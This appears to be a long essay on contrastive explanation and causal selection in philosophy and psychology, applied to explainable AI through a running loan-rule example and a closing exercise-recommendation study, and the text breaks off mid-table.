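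For the loan rule, let I = 1 mean that the applicant earns enough, D = 1 that their debt is low enough, G = 1 that they have a guarantor, and A = 1 that the rule approves the loan. The equation for approval is

A = (I ∧ D) ∨ G,

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The rejected applicant has I = 0, D = 0 and G = 0, so A = 0. An *intervention*, such as G ← 1, sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual equation, and the later variables then follow from the equations as before.

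Halpern and Pearl's definition has had several versions. In the latest, which McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, set out, X = x is an *actual cause* of an event φ if it meets three conditions. (X may be one variable or several, ¬ means "not", and "(M, u) ⊨" means "it is true in model M and context u that".)

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the cause and the event really occurred.
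- **AC2:** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, for some alternative values x′ and some set of variables W whose actual values are w. In words, φ would not have occurred if X had been different, perhaps with certain other variables held at their actual values.
- **AC3:** X = x is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

Having no guarantor (G = 0) was an actual cause of the rejection, because setting G to 1 gives approval. Low income (I = 0) was not an actual cause by itself, because correcting it alone would still leave too much debt. Low income and high debt *together* were an actual cause, because correcting both gives approval and correcting either one alone does not. So the definition gives exactly the two original explanations for the rejection.

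Miller's version replaces the event φ with a pair, the fact φ and the foil ψ. The cause becomes a pair too, ⟨X = x, X = x′⟩, which gives the actual values of some variables and the values they would need for the foil. In McAreavey and Liu's presentation, such a pair is a *contrastive cause* if:

- **CC1:** X = x is a cause of φ, or part of one;
- **CC2:** ψ did not occur;
- **CC3:** under some intervention W ← w, X = x′ would be a cause of ψ, or part of one;
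- **CC4:** each variable in X has different values in x and x′;
- **CC5:** the pair is maximal, so no more variables could be added without breaking CC1 to CC4.

With rejection (A = 0) as the fact and approval (A = 1) as the foil, the pair ⟨G = 0, G = 1⟩ is a contrastive cause. Having no guarantor caused the rejection (CC1), and no approval occurred (CC2). If we intervene to supply a guarantor, the rule yields approval, and the guarantor is a cause of that approval (CC3). The two values of G differ (CC4, which captures Lipton's Difference Condition). We cannot add income or debt to the pair, because G = 0 is already a cause by itself, and any larger set containing it would violate the minimality condition AC3 (CC5).

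The applicant's low income and high debt jointly caused the rejection. If both figures had been good, each would have been a separate cause of the approval, because the bank would have refused the loan if either had been bad. No minimal cause of approval contains both, so the definition gives two further contrastive causes, one for income and one for debt. Each is a real difference between rejection and approval, though correcting only one would not secure the loan.

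A contrastive *explanation* also depends on what the listener already knows. Miller's definition includes the set of contexts that the listener considers possible, and the fact must occur and the foil must not in all of them. The explanation must be a contrastive cause in each of those contexts where its first half holds, contain nothing unnecessary, and tell the listener something they weren't already sure of. Under that last requirement, "no guarantor" can't explain the rejection to someone who knows the loan rule, because they can already work it out from the rejection. The definition assumes that the listener is uncertain about the applicant's details, not about the rule, but most real applicants know their own details and don't know the rule.

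McAreavey and Liu found a more serious fault. Miller based his definition of an explanation on an early one by Halpern and Pearl, which drops the minimality condition AC3 from the causes it uses, so irrelevant facts can be included alongside a real cause. In one of McAreavey and Liu's examples, a forest fire starts if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where benzine has been spilled. The equation has the same form as the loan rule, with lightning in place of the guarantor. The listener is sure that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match there was benzine too. When the question is why there was a fire rather than no fire, Miller's definition accepts both "nobody dropped a match" and "somebody dropped a match" as answers, but it does not return the lightning as an answer.

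McAreavey and Liu propose two replacements. One uses Halpern's revised definition of explanation, under which an explanation must be enough to produce the outcome in every context the listener considers possible, and at least one part of it must belong to an actual cause. This removes the answer that nobody dropped a match and adds the lightning, but only as a trivial explanation, because the listener already knew about it. The revised definition also accepts the match without the benzine, because the listener could deduce the benzine. The philosopher J. Borner complained that this would "confront human agents with riddles". The other replacement follows Borner's definition, which allows an explanation to leave something out only if the listener is already certain of it, so the benzine counts as informative too.

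Both replacements keep Miller's treatment of contrast. McAreavey and Liu prove that all three versions have the same simple structure, provided the fact and the foil can't both occur. In each, a contrastive explanation is a pair. One half is part of an explanation of the fact, and the other would be part of an explanation of the foil after some intervention. The two halves differ, and the pair is as large as possible. The faults came from the underlying definition of an ordinary, non-contrastive explanation, so a better definition can replace it without changing the rest.

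### Is every explanation contrastive?

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel thought that a question with no stated foil, the alternative to what happened, is ambiguous until someone supplies one. Other philosophers think that contrastive explanation is ordinary explanation with something added.

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that explaining why P happened rather than Q means explaining why P happened and why Q did not. If P rules out Q, the second part follows easily, so explaining P is nearly enough. Lipton replies that this can't account for how answers change with the foil. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he and Williams both run especially well and Christie does not. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. On Temple's account, whatever explains Johnson's victory over one of them also explains his victory over the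 other. The account doesn't work for Smith and Jones either, because Smith's having paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it.

Lipton also argues that a contrastive question can be easier to answer than one without a contrast. He went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also showing. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. So a contrastive explanation doesn't always include an explanation of the fact itself. John Carroll answered that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to believe, and points out that if a voter chose Clinton over Trump because they disliked Trump more, that dislike doesn't explain why they chose Clinton over a third candidate.

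Christopher Hitchcock offers Temple's side a better reply. He suggests that explaining why Lipton saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* means explaining why Lipton saw *Jumpers*, *given that he saw one or the other*. Lipton's preference is enough to explain that. This preserves the idea that plain explanation is basic, but Temple's side must then accept that a foil lets the explainer leave things out.

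Van Bouwel and Weber argue that some why-questions are plain, with no hidden foil. In their view, surprised people tend to ask contrastive questions because they expected something else. People who are merely curious may want to know how something came about, and a good answer to that question follows an unbroken chain of causes over time. An engineer with no expectations about the applicant might ask for each step between the three input values and the rejection. Paul Humphreys similarly argued that someone could wonder why a sample of copper burns with a green flame without wondering why it doesn't burn red.

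Reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" gives even these people a foil, but one that doesn't narrow the answer. As Miller reports, Lipton himself showed that answering this question would mean giving all the causes of P. David-Hillel Ruben called the added words "a tedious pleonasm". For Gijsbers, someone who asks why there is a green flame here, and refuses every narrower reading of the question, is asking about every way there might not have been one.

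Gijsbers concludes that the two sides have little left to argue about. A plain question asks for the full explanation, and a contrastive question asks for a fragment of it. Like Lewis, he thinks nobody ever gives the full explanation of a real event. Listing a few sufficient causes is no substitute. If a colleague falls past a third-floor window, it doesn't help much to learn that a second earlier he was falling past the fifth floor with nothing to stop him. Contrastive questions don't have complete answers either, since even the absence of an angel to catch him is part of why the colleague fell rather than staying safely inside.

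Gijsbers's view seems right about falling colleagues, but less so about AI models. "The applicant had no guarantor and missed both financial limits" completely answers why the loan *rule* rejected the application, though not why the applicant's income was low or why the lender adopted the rule. The view also doesn't quite fit the engineer, who wants every step of one process, not every cause of the rejection. So the claim that *all* explanation is contrastive looks too strong. Even without that claim, one output can have several valid explanations, because people often ask about it with different foils, and different parts of the total cause answer those questions.

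### Finding the foil, and what remains after it

A theory of contrast is of little help until it is given a contrast. Lipton did not think he had to explain why people choose one foil over another. Broadbent accepts this for a theory of explanation, but not for a theory of how people pick out "the cause" in morality and law. For example, a court that blames an arsonist rather than the oxygen in the air needs to justify its comparison.

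Users of explanation software often type only "Why?", without naming the alternative they have in mind. Winikoff's algorithm therefore finds every action the agent could have taken instead at that point, and keeps each reason that is relevant to at least one of them. The explanation is unlikely to omit what the user wanted to know, but it is longer than it would be if the user had stated a foil. Feature attribution methods have a built-in comparison with a reference input, or "baseline", which may not be the comparison the user had in mind.

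Even a clearly stated foil often allows more than one answer. In Miller's table, beetles and spiders differ in their legs, their wings, and the number and type of their eyes. Any of these differences could explain why the system chose beetle rather than spider. Lipton acknowledges that real cases seldom if ever contain just one causal difference, and that several differences may work together or against one another.

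In Broadbent's example, Able and Baker both propose to Suzy, who accepts Able. When her mother asks why she chose Able rather than Baker, "because Able proposed" fails the Difference Condition, since Baker proposed too. "Because he is a devastating logician" passes if Baker is a mediocre logician and Able's skill at logic was one cause of her choice, but Broadbent doubts her mother would accept it. For this reason, Lipton considered the condition necessary for a good contrastive explanation but not generally sufficient.

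Suppose the loan applicant now asks, "Why did you reject me and approve my cousin?", and the cousin had an income of 60, a debt of 10 and a guarantor. The lender could cite the guarantor or the finances, and both answers would meet the Difference Condition. To choose between such answers, Lipton appealed to "further principles of causal selection".

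## Which of the relevant causes do people select, and is the choice arbitrary?

Even when several causes remain after a contrast is specified, people rarely have trouble naming just one. If lightning starts a forest fire, they mention the lightning and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. Philosophers call this choice causal selection.

Mill called the way people select among causes capricious. Lewis observed in *Causation* that people may select the abnormal causes, those under human control, those they consider good or bad, or just those they want to talk about. He declined to theorise about these "principles of invidious discrimination" because he wanted to know what makes something a cause at all.

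In *Causal selection and egalitarianism* (2024), Bebb and Beebee attribute to Lewis a view they call *egalitarianism*. On this view, our ordinary concept of causation treats everything an effect depended on as equally a cause of it, even though some causes are more worth mentioning than others. An egalitarian would say that the causes of an email being sent include the click on "send", the flow of electricity to the laptop, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion.

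Hesslow thought that anyone who knows which cases people are comparing can predict which cause they will choose. People who compare a forest fire with forests that don't burn will choose lightning over oxygen, because the unburned forests also have oxygen but most of them have not just been struck by lightning. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, also argues that selection follows regular patterns, and that these patterns often serve a purpose.

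Lewis could accept that people select causes by strict rules and still insist that the oxygen was as much a cause as the lightning. Experiments can show whether people's selections follow a pattern, but it is harder to settle whether the selected cause deserves to be called *the* cause more than the others do.

### Unusual conditions

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to read about a man who died on his way home from work when a truck hit his car. In one version he left at his usual time but took an unusual route, and in the other he took his usual route but left early. Readers then completed a sentence that began "If only". Among those whose sentences changed his route or departure time, most changed whichever had been unusual that day, although either change would have saved him.

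This experiment measured which events people imagine happening differently, and only indirectly which ones they regard as causes. Quillien and Lucas (2023) note in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* that the event people find easiest to imagine happening differently is not always the one they judge the most important cause.

Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people look for an *abnormal condition*, one that passes both a counterfactual test and a contrastive test. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people blamed the failed seals in a booster rocket, not the oxygen. Both pass the counterfactual test because the explosion needed both. Only the failed seals also pass the contrastive test, since they distinguish this flight from a normal one, while oxygen was present at every successful launch.

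Cheng and Novick (1991) explained the difference between causes and mere enabling conditions by how potential causes vary with the effect within a "focal set", the events that the context implies. Oxygen hardly varies from one forest to another, so it can't explain why some burn. According to Woodward, their participants did not count a condition as a cause at all if it was *always* present, rather than normally present. He therefore prefers the example of a lit match and dry leaves, where people can recognise both as causes and still favour the match.

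"Abnormal" can mean rare or contrary to a rule. In a story by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups usually take them. One assistant and one professor each take a pen, and the receptionist later has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Eighteen students read the story, and on average they agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did, even though the professor's behaviour was not rare. In a later study by other researchers, professors always took pens and assistants never did, and people still tended to blame the professor.

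### What the hearer already knows

Mill's footnote suggested that people instead mention the condition the hearer needs to learn about. Slugoski and colleagues tested something close to this in *Attribution in conversational context*. In their second experiment, speakers explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the enquirer already knew. People who closely monitor the impression they make on others were no more likely than anyone else to tailor their explanations, and if anything slightly less likely, although the researchers had reason to expect the effect mainly from them.

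Hilton (1991) treats explanation as part of conversation, so the usual rules of conversation apply to it. A good explanation should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear.

Choosing the abnormal cause and choosing the cause the hearer doesn't know about often lead to the same answer, since people already take normal conditions for granted. The two differ when the hearer knows about the abnormal condition. Someone who has read that Challenger's seals failed learns nothing new from "the seals failed". A better answer for them would be that the cold had stiffened the seals. Both answers are equally accurate, and an engineer might give each to a different person.

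### When both causes are needed, and when either is enough

Whether people prefer abnormal causes depends on how the causes relate to the outcome, as Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) showed in *Normality and actual causal strength*. In one of their stories, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and a motion detector goes off. Some participants read that the detector needs two people to set it off, and others that one person is enough. Suzy is supposed to be there in every version of the story, but Billy only in some. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off.

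The first experiment used four such stories, and each of the 426 participants in the analysis read one version of one story. The second, with 370 participants, replaced broken rules with unlikely events. The table gives the average ratings.

| What made the cause abnormal | How the causes worked | Rating if abnormal | Rating if normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke a rule | Both were needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
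| It broke a rule | Either was enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| It was unlikely | Both were needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| It was unlikely | Either was enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

When the outcome needed both causes, people favoured the abnormal one. When either was enough, they rated a cause *higher* if it was normal. This reversal counts against the idea that people call the rule-breaker the cause because they want to blame someone. Billy behaves just as badly when one person is enough to set off the detector, but in that case breaking the rule lowers his rating as a cause.

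Blame may still have some influence. Breaking a rule raised the ratings less in the one story with a good outcome, in which the characters get a car started. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to give wrongdoers credit for good results.

Whether people select a cause also depends on how normal the other cause is. In an earlier study, Alex wins a game if he gets heads on a coin flip and a high enough total on two dice. He gets heads and rolls a 12. People were less inclined to say he won because of the coin if he had needed more than 11, which is unlikely, than if he had needed more than 2, even though the coin did the same thing in both versions. This effect disappeared when either the coin or the dice alone could win the game.

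### Calculating which cause stands out

Icard and colleagues explain these results with a formula. Where P(C) is the probability of cause C, its strength is

(1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

Necessity is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without C, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the probability that C would bring about the outcome if background conditions varied. On this account, people sometimes imagine C not happening and check whether it was necessary, and sometimes imagine it happening and check whether it was sufficient. Since people also find it easier to imagine others following rules than breaking them, P(C) can stand for normality in both senses.

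Quillien and Lucas describe a game that illustrates the calculation. Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes. The first contains one green ball and nine black ones, and the second contains four blue balls and six black ones. She wins only if she draws both the green ball and a blue one, and she does. Did she win because of the green ball or the blue one?

Both draws were necessary. The green ball would be enough whenever she also drew a blue one, which has a probability of 0.4, so its strength is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. The blue ball's strength is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, so the rarer green ball is the stronger cause. If either colour had been enough to win, neither draw would have been necessary and each would have been sufficient. The strengths would then be 0.1 for green and 0.4 for blue, making blue the stronger cause.

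Quillien and Lucas propose a different calculation. People imagine many ways the game could have gone, and the stronger cause is the one more closely correlated with winning across those imagined games. (When other factors influence both the cause and the outcome, the model uses a more general measure of how much changing the cause would change the outcome.)

Start with the probabilities alone. In 1,000 games, Alice would draw the green ball about 100 times and a blue ball about 400 times, and she would win about 40 times. She never wins without either colour, but she wins 40% of the games in which she draws green and only 10% of those in which she draws blue. For a cause C and an outcome E, the correlation is

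r = [P(C and E) − P(C)P(E)] / √[P(C)(1 − P(C))P(E)(1 − P(E))].

- **Green:** (0.04 − 0.1 × 0.04) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.61
- **Blue:** (0.04 − 0.4 × 0.04) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 0.25

If either colour is enough to win, the same formula gives about 0.36 for green and 0.88 for blue. So this model also reproduces the reversal that Icard and colleagues found.

The full model also assumes that people imagine cases close to what happened. For each box, they copy Alice's actual draw with probability *s*, and otherwise draw again at random. The value of *s* that best fitted Quillien and Lucas's experiments was 0.73. Alice would then draw green in about 76% of imagined games (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1) and blue in about 84%. The correlations become roughly 0.75 for green and 0.58 for blue, so green's is still higher, but by less.

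### Testing the model

Two experiments show why closeness to the actual event matters. A player draws a ball from each of three boxes, with chances of 5%, 50% and 95% of getting a coloured one, and needs at least two coloured balls to win. In the first experiment, the player drew three coloured balls. Participants rated the draw from the 50% box as most responsible for the win (6.52 on a nine-point scale), ahead of the 5% box (5.52) and the 95% box (5.12), so they were not just picking the rarest cause. In many imagined games, the 95% box supplies a coloured ball and the 5% box doesn't, so the result depends on the 50% box.

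In the second experiment, the player drew a black ball from the 95% box and won with the other two. Participants now favoured the 5% box over the 50% box, by 7.65 to 6.36. They had practised the same game with the same odds as the first group, so the odds alone can't explain the difference. With *s* set to zero, the model's predictions don't depend on what the player actually drew, and they fitted these ratings poorly.

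Woodward thinks a simpler explanation is enough. Three pairs of coloured balls can win the game, and he suggests that people pick the most likely available pair, then the less likely ball in it. When all three boxes produce coloured balls, people would pick the 50% box. When the 95% box doesn't produce one, only one pair is left, and people would pick its less likely member, the 5% box. His explanation doesn't need *s*, but it assumes that people choose in two steps, and he applies it only to these two results.

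Another experiment is harder to explain this way. In a game like pinball, the top flipper sends a ball to one side, where a second flipper knocks it into a winning bucket. A third flipper, on the other side, never touches the ball. People rated the top flipper as much more of a cause when the third one pointed away from its bucket (7.11) than when it pointed towards it (4.95). That makes sense, because when the third flipper pointed towards its bucket, the ball would have gone in whichever side the top flipper sent it to. But where the third flipper *usually* pointed also made a small difference, which Quillien and Lucas's model predicted and the formula from Icard and colleagues did not.

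Different experiments favour different models. In an experiment with 37 participants, a player needed three coloured balls and drew four, so no single draw was necessary. Participants rated the unlikely draws higher, as the correlation model predicts and the necessity-and-sufficiency formula does not. In a different game with 545 participants, the formula fitted the average ratings better. Quillien and Lucas tested only one version of the formula, and Icard and colleagues had left open how to define necessity and sufficiency.

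Neither model explains selection completely. Quillien and Lucas don't say how people decide which possibilities to consider. When houseplants die, for example, nobody considers that the Pope could have watered them. Their equations also leave out moral rules, although Quillien and Lucas suggest that these rules affect which causes people select by changing which alternatives they imagine.

### Why select causes in this way?

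Even if people select causes in a regular way, the habit might be pointless. Woodward considers four reasons why it could be sensible. They give the same result in many simple cases, but each implies that selection answers a slightly different question.

A useful cause is one that was necessary for the outcome and would usually be sufficient to produce it. The formula from Icard and colleagues combines necessity and sufficiency. Woodward is impressed by how well it fits the data, but he wants to know why people should weight the two in this way. Judea Pearl's formula for the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient weights them differently and doesn't produce the reversal.

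One proposal is that people cite the cause that is the best point of intervention. Someone who wants to start a fire can usually find dry leaves but has to supply a match, so it makes sense to cite the match. If either of two diseases is enough to kill, someone who wants to prevent deaths should tackle the common one, so it makes sense to cite that disease. The first example is about producing an outcome, though, and the second is about preventing one. Someone who wanted to prevent the fire could remove either the match or the leaves. Defenders reply that the selected cause is at least never the worse place to intervene. That is true if only frequency matters, but some causes are much harder to change than others. A forest manager can clear dry leaves but can't stop lightning, even though lightning is rarer.

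A doctor who sees symptoms that either of two diseases could produce, and who has no other information, should suspect the more common one. People may treat "which caused it?" as the same kind of causal attribution problem, even when they know that both causes are present, a proposal Woodward credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng. When both causes were needed, the proposal works only if people turn the question around and ask what would explain the absence of the effect. Either a missing match or a lack of dry leaves would be enough to prevent a fire, and a missing match is the more common reason, so people select the match when there is a fire. This gives the right answer, but in a roundabout way.

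A cause has **robust sufficiency** if it would produce the same outcome under many different conditions. Suppose malnutrition kills only in combination with an infection, but any of a large number of infections would be enough. A patient who had avoided the infection that killed them might well have died of another, but none of these infections would have been fatal without the malnutrition. On this view, malnutrition is the better cause to cite, however common it is.

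The other rationales also lead to different selections in the malnutrition case. Malnutrition is more common than any particular infection, so the necessity-and-sufficiency formula favours the infection, which is also what a doctor would probably write on the death certificate. But someone who wants to save lives would do better to treat the malnutrition than to fight each infection separately. Woodward knows of no experiment that tests which cause people would select. He thinks there is a good case for selecting malnutrition even if most people don't, so a rationale can be used to criticise how people select causes as well as to explain it.

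A result from Tobias Gerstenberg and Icard is hard for several of the rationales to explain. In their animations, two moving balls both had to hit a third to send it through a gate, but barriers sometimes stopped them. When barriers stopped both balls, participants chose each ball about half the time as the explanation for why the third stayed out. Because either stoppage was enough to keep the third ball out, the formula predicts that people will cite the ball that barriers usually stop. The intervention account predicts the same if people want to prevent what happened.

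Woodward points out that the intervention account does fit if people want to *reproduce* what happened, since stopping either ball would do that. But the account explains very little if its defenders can choose the goal after seeing the result. They need an independent way to tell which goal people have.

### Is the selected cause more truly the cause?

The regular patterns are a problem for egalitarians. If people understand the word "cause" and consistently deny that the assistant caused the pen problem, the ordinary concept may not treat all causes equally. Bebb and Beebee reply that this does not follow, because egalitarians can explain the denials in two ways.

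They could argue that people are making a mistake, perhaps because the psychological process behind selection is biased, for instance by a desire to blame. Experiments that identify the process won't necessarily show whether it is a bias. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people focus on abnormal events because it is easier to imagine normal alternatives to them, and they consider this a sensible way to find good interventions. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer accept the same process but regard it as a bias, like other errors people make when some possibilities come to mind more easily than others.

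Egalitarians could also argue that the answers reflect what is worth saying rather than what people believe. "The assistant caused the problem" suggests that the assistant did something wrong. A participant might reject the sentence for that reason, even while knowing that the problem also depended on the assistant's pen.

Bebb and Beebee find evidence on both sides:

- In a study of a collision by Randolph Clarke and colleagues, participants rated whether a driver who had obeyed the traffic lights was "one of the causes". Only 38% agreed even slightly. Reminding people that the collision had many causes made no difference.
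- In an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, a computer deleted emails because two people had logged on, one of them against the rules. More than 90% of participants said it happened because *both* had logged on, when they could choose that answer.
- In a study by Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann, two chemicals killed plants only in combination, and one gardener had used a forbidden chemical. People who read a description of how the chemicals worked rated him as more of a cause than the gardener who had used the permitted one. People who learned the same thing from a series of examples rated the two gardeners about equally.

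Knobe and Fraser tried to separate belief from conversation by asking both what it would be appropriate for a witness to say and what the witness actually believed. The rule-breaker still scored much higher on belief, which counts against the egalitarian view, but the study was very small. Bebb and Beebee conclude that the experiments do not settle whether the ordinary concept is egalitarian. They recommend asking whether something was "*a* cause" and letting participants rate all the causes together.

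Woodward doubts that the debate concerns a single concept. Normality affects some causal judgements but not others. For example, if Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock would have hit it, Suzy's throw was the cause and Billy's was not, however often each of them throws rocks. People have to decide which causes were relevant before they can decide which one is worth singling out, and both questions can have objective answers.

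The loan rule shows how much those answers can differ. Every rejection needs both a missing guarantor and a failed financial test (on income, debt or both). Suppose that 95% of a lender's applicants have no guarantor, 30% fail the financial test, and the two are unrelated. The formula from Icard and colleagues gives the failed test a strength of 0.985 and the missing guarantor a strength of 0.335, so we should expect people who know these figures to say that the failed test caused the rejection. If another lender uses the same rule, but 30% of its applicants have no guarantor and 95% fail the test, the two strengths are swapped and we should expect people to cite the missing guarantor.

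The rule, the applicant's details and the changes that would have secured the loan are the same at both lenders; only the other applicants differ. Selection is therefore far from arbitrary here, but it can't show that only one of the two explanations is correct. It can help a lender predict which true explanation an applicant will find natural.

If the ordinary concept of causation is not egalitarian, "the missing guarantor caused the rejection" might be false in everyday English at the first lender and true at the second. The rejection would still depend on the missing guarantor at both lenders, and the argument from Mill relies only on that weaker claim.

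A preference for the abnormal can also lead people to a false explanation. Changing jobs twice in a year is unusual, so an applicant who has done so may suspect that this caused the rejection, even though the loan rule doesn't take job changes into account. The models of selection don't cover this mistake, because they apply only to conditions that people already know to be causes.

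## What did Miller conclude for explainable AI, and have experiments borne it out?

AI researchers learned about the philosophy and psychology of contrast and selection largely through Miller's review, which first circulated in 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and discussed a smaller set in detail. He focused on "everyday" explanations of why a particular event or decision happened. He largely left aside scientific explanations of more general relationships, because he thought users lose trust in a system when they can't make sense of something it has just done.

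Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He and two colleagues had earlier checked a small sample of work in the field and found that it rarely drew on social science. They called this "the inmates running the asylum", because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help an ordinary user.

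### Four findings and their consequences for design

The first of Miller's four findings is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing (the fact) happened rather than another (the foil). Miller thinks this makes a designer's job harder in one way, because users often leave out the foil and the system has to ask for it or infer it. The system could use eye movements or gestures, or take the normal case as the default. A program that diagnoses glaucoma, for example, could compare a patient with typical people who don't have the disease. But he thinks contrast also makes the job easier, because the foil shows which part of the model puzzles the user, and the system only has to explain a difference. Miller found that most software built to answer contrastive questions didn't use this advantage and instead gave one full explanation of the fact and another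 of the foil.

People also select which causes to mention when they explain an event. Hilton drew the causal chain for Kahneman and Tversky's story about a man who died on his way home from work. The story takes up a few paragraphs, but the diagram has more than 20 events and 30 causes, and people mention only a few of them. Machine-learning researchers were already selecting what to include in explanations, mostly by picking the features that mattered most to the model's decision, but Miller knew of no study that had based the selection on how people select causes. He suggested that designers label causes as abnormal, intentional or controllable where they can, so that a system could mention those first.

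His third finding is that "probabilities probably don't matter". He adds that truth and likelihood do matter, but that citing a statistic satisfies people less than citing a cause. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam will not be content to hear that most of the class got about 50%. People also don't always prefer the most likely explanation. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. They tended to choose the single disease even when she gave them figures that made the combination more probable, although the figures weakened the preference. Miller concludes that a system should consider how likely an explanation is, how simple and general it is, and how well it fits what the user already believes.

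Statistics and causes are harder to separate for a trained model. In Miller's imaginary dialogue, the user asks how the arthropod classifier knows that spiders have eight legs. The classifier answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider". That statistic also caused the system to associate eight legs with spiders.

The last finding is that explanations are social. An explainer passes on knowledge in a conversation and adjusts it to what the other person seems to know. Miller concluded that a system should therefore remember what it has already told the user, keep some record of what the user knows, and be ready for a user who doesn't accept its first answer. EDGE, a program Alison Cawsey built in the early 1990s, did some of this by asking users whether they knew particular facts and adjusting its later explanations to their answers. Miller thought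 the newer work on machine learning had mostly neglected such dialogue.

### Why attribution is not yet explanation

Miller's claim that causal attribution is not causal explanation relies on Hilton's division of explaining into two stages. First, someone diagnoses what caused the event. Then they convey the cause to another person in a way that resolves that person's puzzle. Attribution covers only the first stage. It may take investigators years after a plane crash, but Miller considers it the easiest part in many cases for an AI model, because the causes are already in the program.

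A list of Alice's top three SHAP features involves some selection, but the features are ranked by the size of their share, regardless of what Alice asked. If she wants to know why the bank accepted her last year but not this time, the largest share may belong to something that hasn't changed since.

Miller's review includes evidence that a designer who shows the user everything, rather than choosing what to include, may weaken the effect of the relevant facts. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger told participants that a student named David studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict things such as his grades. Some participants also read irrelevant facts about David, and their predictions were less extreme. In a later study, the effect disappeared when the researchers said that they had picked the facts at random. People seem to assume that whatever they are told is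 relevant. A lender that surrounds "you had no guarantor" with ten true but irrelevant facts about the application may therefore make the lack of a guarantor seem less decisive than it was.

### From human explanation to AI explanation

Nearly all of Miller's evidence comes from people explaining human behaviour, physical events and invented stories to other people. It is good evidence about what people ask, what they mention and what satisfies them, but the review offers much less support for the claim that AI systems should explain themselves in the same way. Miller cites an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect human-like explanations from them. He calls human explanation "a good way to start" on the problem, and accepts that it won't be feasible to apply his findings everywhere.

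Even where they are feasible, there is a problem, because Miller describes human selection as biased and then recommends that machines learn from it. For example, people explaining why they find spiders scary tend to mention the legs and not their parents' fear of spiders, although people with the phobia are more likely to have relatives who share it. Miller reports an early system that compared people in photographs and imitated this bias towards inherent features to make its explanations more acceptable. Copying a bias that draws attention away from real causes is odd when the user wants to know why the system did something, even if the explanations become more acceptable.

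One experiment in the review also fits poorly with the finding about selection. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). Participants understood the recommender best when the explanations were both sound and complete, though these took more effort. They liked sound but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification. A good selective explanation is also sound but incomplete. The explanations in the experiment may have left out the wrong things, but the result is a reason to be wary of assuming that people always prefer less complete explanations.

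Miller's remark that persuasion can sometimes matter more than the true cause also conflicts with another part of his review, where he follows Hilton in treating truth as necessary for a good explanation. His example is "a less likely explanation that is more convincing", which might get people to act in a positive way. A doctor weighing several uncertain diagnoses might be justified in giving such an explanation. But a lender that runs the loan rule knows why the rule refused an application, so a "less likely" explanation would be false. Miller also expects people to be sceptical of a system's explanations if they know the explanations are meant to win their trust.

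### Comparing the AI's choice with a likely human choice

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports the best direct test of the first finding. Its 628 participants chose exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who is not very active, wants more muscle and flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. Participants picked one of seven exercises for her, and the AI suggested pilates.

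An ordinary explanation, which the researchers call unilateral, listed everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive one compared pilates with resistance training, the exercise many people would choose. According to this explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

To produce such comparisons without asking users for a foil, Buçinca and colleagues built two models that score how well an exercise y suits a person x:

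score = w · g(x, y).

Here g(x, y) is a list of numbers for how well the exercise matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and w gives the weight of each. One set of weights, wₑ, came from the choices of an expert in kinesiology (the study of human movement). The other came from the choices of ordinary people recruited online, and supplied the foil. The system then calculated

Δ = wₑ ∘ g(x, fact) − wₑ ∘ g(x, foil),

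where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Positive entries in Δ are respects in which the AI's suggestion is better, and negative entries are respects in which the foil is better. Where the two exercises tie, the entry is zero and drops out of the explanation, much as Lipton's Difference Condition would require. Finally, GPT-4 turned the result into prose.

Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks under one of five conditions, then five more alone. The AI was right in about 71% of the tasks. The table gives the average share of correct answers in the last five tasks (adjusted for the first five), the share of correct answers in the middle 14, and how often participants followed the AI when it was wrong.

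| Condition | Correct afterwards, alone | Correct during the 14 tasks | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% | n/a |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
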